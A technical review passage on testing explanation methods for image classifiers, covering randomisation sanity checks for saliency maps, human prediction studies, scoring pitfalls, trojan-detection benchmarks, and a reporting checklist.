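A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, based two tests on this idea:

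1. Replace the trained weights with random ones, and compute the map for the same photograph again. Adebayo and colleagues did this cumulatively from the output layer downwards, and also for one layer at a time.
2. Shuffle the labels of the training images, and train a new network until it has memorised them. Then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and of smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. Guided backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU only if both the ReLU's input and the backward signal are positive, and it is popular because its maps have clean outlines. An edge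 detector, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar maps.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. In the ImageNet experiment, the shape of a bird remained visible in their maps after the weights in several blocks of the network had been randomised. The rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation between absolute values did not. A four-pixel image with values (0, 0, 1, 1), where the last two pixels belong to a white digit on black, can show why. With a trained gradient of (3, −2, 4, −1), gradient × input is (0, 0, 4, −1). With a random gradient of (−1, 5, −2, 3), it is (0, 0, −2, 3). Both maps mark the digit and leave the background blank, but the signs are reversed.

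Even an untrained network can give a structured gradient map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform area, this pattern is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant there and edges stand out, whatever the filter's weights. The architecture therefore acts as an unintended prior.

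#### The dispute over what the test shows

Later researchers accepted that a map should depend on the network but questioned whether the test measures this well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. In a picture that contains only a digit, an untrained network may respond to the digit just as a trained one does, so the two networks' maps could be similar and both be correct.

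They therefore built tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In the digit task, each image held a digit and sometimes an added shape, and separate networks learned to name the digit or the shape. In the photograph task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave different maps for trained and untrained networks, and in the published examples it marked the relevant object, so its earlier failure was partly due to the images used. The photograph task is less conclusive than the digit task because the network was only about 77% accurate and may not have relied on the intended object every time.

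Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The first is that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. The second is that connections that skip layers preserved much of the output in a ResNet-34, and the class scores before and after randomising some of the layers were clearly correlated.

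The other problem is that noise helps a method pass. A map of random noise is uncorrelated with any other map, so it does very well on the test without explaining anything. Suppose the maps before and after randomisation share a pattern with variance 1, and each also contains independent noise with variance 3. Their correlation is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If smoothing reduces the noise variance to 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.67, although the pattern depends on the weights as much as before. A smoothness prior can therefore make a method look less sensitive to the network than it is.

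*FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop disease classifier on 40 pictures of apple leaves and measured the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation.

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad also pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM. *FedXCrop* concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map, and warns against taking the better pointing result at face value. That is sensible, but both of Binder and colleagues' objections apply to the first two rows, because most of the network was intact in those rows and SmoothGrad averages away noise. The last row is the fairer comparison, and the two methods are much closer there.

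The test's results also conflict with those of other tests. Binder and colleagues blurred regions of photographs in order of saliency and measured the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although it did worse than all three under randomisation. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) argues that methods that fail the randomisation test cannot help users understand a model, however well they do on other measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic.

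The result also depends on the test's design. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that how the new weights are drawn can affect it. The most convincing version of the test randomises the whole network, compares signed maps where the sign has a meaning, and uses pictures with more than one object. If a method's maps still do not change, the method is unsuitable for explaining what the network has learned.

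The same control works for feature visualisation. Optimising with the same prior on an untrained network shows what the prior and the architecture produce without the network's training. If a generator still produces a dog on a lawn, neither the dog nor the lawn is good evidence about the trained network.

### Asking people to predict the response

An image that explains a unit should help people predict what the unit will respond to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this explanation utility and defines it as a difference:

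utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The subtraction matters because people can often guess correctly without any explanation. A useful study also includes an alternative that is easy to produce. For synthetic images, the obvious one is the set of photographs that excite the unit most.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* with ImageNet photographs as explanations of channels in Inception V1. Participants saw reference images of one kind, some that excited a channel strongly and others that excited it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly.

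Ten participants were right in 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. Using channels that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret did not change the ranking.

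This design gives photographs an advantage, because the two images to choose between were also photographs. It is still the relevant comparison for understanding how a network handles photographs, but it does not rule out the earlier argument that synthetic images can separate things that occur together in photographs, such as a bird and a branch.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* In a task like the one in the later MACO study, they showed people two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, with a 90 × 90 pixel square hiding part of each. One square lowered the channel's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Each of five groups of 50 people saw a different set of references.

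| Study and task | Synthetic images | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, two photographs, nine references | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, two photographs, one reference | 65% | 73% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, two hidden squares, nine references | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

The synthetic images had a utility of about 7 percentage points. Photographs did practically as well, as did a mixture of both and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore found no evidence that synthetic images give a better causal understanding. The accuracy without references shows that people can guess part of the answer, for instance by assuming that hiding the main object matters most.

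*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine networks using more than 130,000 responses, collected in the format with two photographs. It found that neither larger models nor larger datasets made units easier to interpret.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed that this format inflates the scores. They replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of the activation ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Chance was 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could work by elimination, because the weakly exciting references still showed what the unit does not respond to. In the original study, the ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer, 83% to 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the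 order, leaving about 26 points for the transformer and 23 for the ResNet-50.

In the replacement task, participants see a MACO image, nine photographs that activate a feature, and heatmaps for those photographs. They then either click where they expect the feature to respond in a new photograph or describe the feature in words, so they can't answer by eliminating a second option. Among six vision transformers, people located the features of ViT-B/16, an ordinary supervised network, better than those of four newer models trained on broader tasks.

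Participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, even though DINOv2 scored lowest on clicks and on agreement between descriptions, so people's impressions of how well they understand a feature can be misleading. We can't tell from the study how much the MACO images contributed, because everyone saw them together with the photographs and heatmaps. Clicks were also judged correct only by comparison with another saliency method, RISE, though the broad ranking of the networks held when Colin and colleagues used a different scoring method.

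The studies of MACO and of VITAL by Görgün and colleagues suggest that newer synthetic images help more than older ones, but neither compares them with photographs in the prediction task. Anyone who proposes a new prior should include that comparison.

### Checking whether the network processes the images alike

A visualisation can be easy to recognise and still excite a unit by an unusual route. Geirhos and colleagues tested this for class images from Inception-V1, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They recorded the activations in each layer for three kinds of pairs and computed the average rank correlation for each:

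- two photographs of the same class, r_same
- photographs of two different classes, r_diff
- a photograph and a class image of the same class, r_vis

They then placed the class images on a common scale:

similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

If the correlations in a layer were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.23, the similarity would be 0.1. A value of 1 would mean that the network processes a class image of a cat much as it processes a photograph of a cat. A value of 0 would mean that it processes them no more similarly than it processes photographs of a cat and a pizza.

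The similarity was roughly zero in the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. A difference in the early layers would be expected, since synthetic images have different colours and textures from natural ones. But the middle layers are supposed to detect parts of objects, and an image that explains how the network recognises cats should activate the same part detectors as a photo of a cat.

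The test covers one network, one visualisation method and only class scores. Geirhos and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient, so passing it would not prove that an image is faithful. The test is also much less informative for VITAL, which optimises nearly the same quantity.

#### What visualisation can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether someone with a perfect visualisation of a unit could predict the unit's value for a new image. This person would know the images that excite the unit most and least, and its value for both.

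A unit with two pixels shows the difficulty. Let each pixel lie between 0 and 1, and compare

s(x) = (x₁ + 3x₂)/4 and s′(x) = (3x₁ + x₂)/4

Both units have their maximum of 1 at the image (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. For the image (1, 0), the first unit's value is 0.25 and the second's is 0.75. The visualisations therefore don't show whether a unit's value for this image is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

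The general proof likewise shows that every function in a wide class has a counterpart with the same extremes and very different values elsewhere. Always guessing the midpoint between the maximum and the minimum is wrong by at most half the range, and no method of predicting from the two images can guarantee a smaller error. This holds for neural networks in general, including trained ones, even if the person knows that the unit's value never falls as a pixel value rises. A partial exception is a unit whose value is known to change only slowly with the image, because the extremes can then show which end of the range a new image's value is closer to.

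These limits apply to guarantees, and a unit in a real network is not the worst case of its class. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study predicted responses from synthetic images far better than chance, although the task was relatively easy because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the activation range.

The proof concerns images that maximise the unit within a hard bound, and this bound hides the sizes of the weights, as in the earlier linear example. With a squared penalty instead, the best images for the two units above are proportional to (1, 3) and (3, 1), which tells the units apart. For a nonlinear unit, however, a penalised image reveals the gradient only at that image, so the reply is limited.

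Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest what a unit might detect, but advise against using them to confirm it. They also showed that someone who can alter a network can falsify its visualisations while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged.

### Scoring saliency maps

Saliency maps have more automatic tests than class images do, because one can edit the photograph and run the network again. The deletion and insertion tests described earlier average the class probability over all the steps, and this average should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

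Both tests can favour one kind of map for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Suppose four regions A, B, C and D lie side by side. The network adds 0.5 to its output if A and B are both visible, and another 0.5 if C and D are both visible. By symmetry, all four regions matter equally, so neither order in the table is more accurate.

| Order of regions | Output during insertion | Average | Output during deletion | Average |
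|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (neighbours together) | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, C, B, D (scattered) | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.375 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 |

The smooth order scores better on insertion because it completes a recognisable part sooner, while the scattered order scores better on deletion because it breaks both parts sooner. A smoothness prior could therefore raise the insertion score without making the map more accurate. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives 0.25 for both orders, so the combined score is more reliable in this example, although the two effects may not cancel in a real network.

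Both results also depend on the fill. The deletion test is partly circular for optimised masks, because the mask was chosen to lower the same probability that the test measures. Testing the mask with a different fill from the one used to optimise it makes the result more independent of the optimisation.

In the pointing game, blurring the map can turn a miss into a hit. Take a row of nine pixels with saliency values

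0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0

where the object covers the sixth to the eighth pixel and the third is part of a watermark that the network relies on. The highest value is on the watermark, so the map misses. After a blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, the watermark has a value of 2.5 and the middle of the object has 3, so the map scores a hit. The blurred map gets a better score for hiding the network's strongest evidence.

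A preference for the centre also raises scores, since pointing at the middle of VOC photographs scored highly. An area prior can do the same on tests that compare a mask with the object's outline, even if the network used only a small part of the object, because a mask of roughly the usual object size will overlap many objects well.

All these localisation tests assume that the network uses the object. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared maps with outlined regions in chest X-rays, among other images, and found that larger models did not consistently score better. A low score may mean that the map is wrong or that the network relies on something outside the outline.

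Tests with a known answer avoid this ambiguity. In Yona and Greenfeld's digit-and-shape task, a network that classifies the shape with 99% accuracy must be using the shape, so a map that marks the digit is wrong. But these images are simple, and a method that works on them may still fail on ordinary photographs.

### Finding planted faults

Another way to know the right answer is to plant a fault in a realistic classifier. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier to give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appeared. Their benchmark has 12 of these planted faults, called trojans. The triggers are small patches, changes in the style of the whole picture, or ordinary objects.

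They gave 16 saliency methods photographs that already contained the trigger. The methods often failed to mark it, even though the test was easier than looking for an unknown fault, when no such photographs would be available. Methods that synthesise images don't need to be given the trigger, because optimising for the wrong answer can produce it. Casper and colleagues tested seven of these by showing people the resulting images and asking them to pick the right trigger from eight options. With the best method, people were right about half of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. That method searched through a generator, so a strong prior can evidently help people recognise a fault.

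A 2024 competition at the SaTML conference used the same benchmark and produced a new record on it, but its report, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition*, concludes that helping people diagnose trojans reliably remains difficult.

These results are more relevant to practice than ratings of clarity, because they show whether a method reveals something people did not already know. But planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, because each has a single trigger with a strong effect. Multiple-choice answers also let participants rule out options, as in the studies with two photographs. The choice of prior should also take account of the type of trigger, since a prior that favours one object in the centre is poorly suited to a trigger that changes the style of the whole picture.

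### A protocol for reporting

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a saliency map has a meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The same reasoning applies to feature visualisation. A short report for either kind of result could cover the following points:

1. The exact target: the network and its training, the layer and unit, and whether the method uses the class score or the probability.
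2. The complete prior: every penalty with its weight and exponent, the reference colour or fill, the transformations, any generator and its training data, and any smoothing applied afterwards.
3. The optimisation: the starting image, the optimiser, the step size, the number of steps and the stopping rule.
4. The selection: how many seeds, units or photographs there were, and how the researcher chose the ones on display. A random sample should accompany any hand-picked examples.
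5. The display: whether the map shows signed or absolute values, and how the researcher scaled the colours.
6. Results under at least one different kind of prior, with a note of which features persisted.
7. The result of the same procedure on an untrained network and, for a visualisation, on several unrelated units.
8. For a visualisation, the photographs that excite the unit most, and the unit's value for both these and the synthetic image.
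9. For a map, insertion and deletion scores with two fills, next to the scores of a centred blob and an edge detector.
10. A prediction that could fail, such as "hiding the spoon will lower the score more than hiding the jar", and the outcome on photographs that played no part in forming it.
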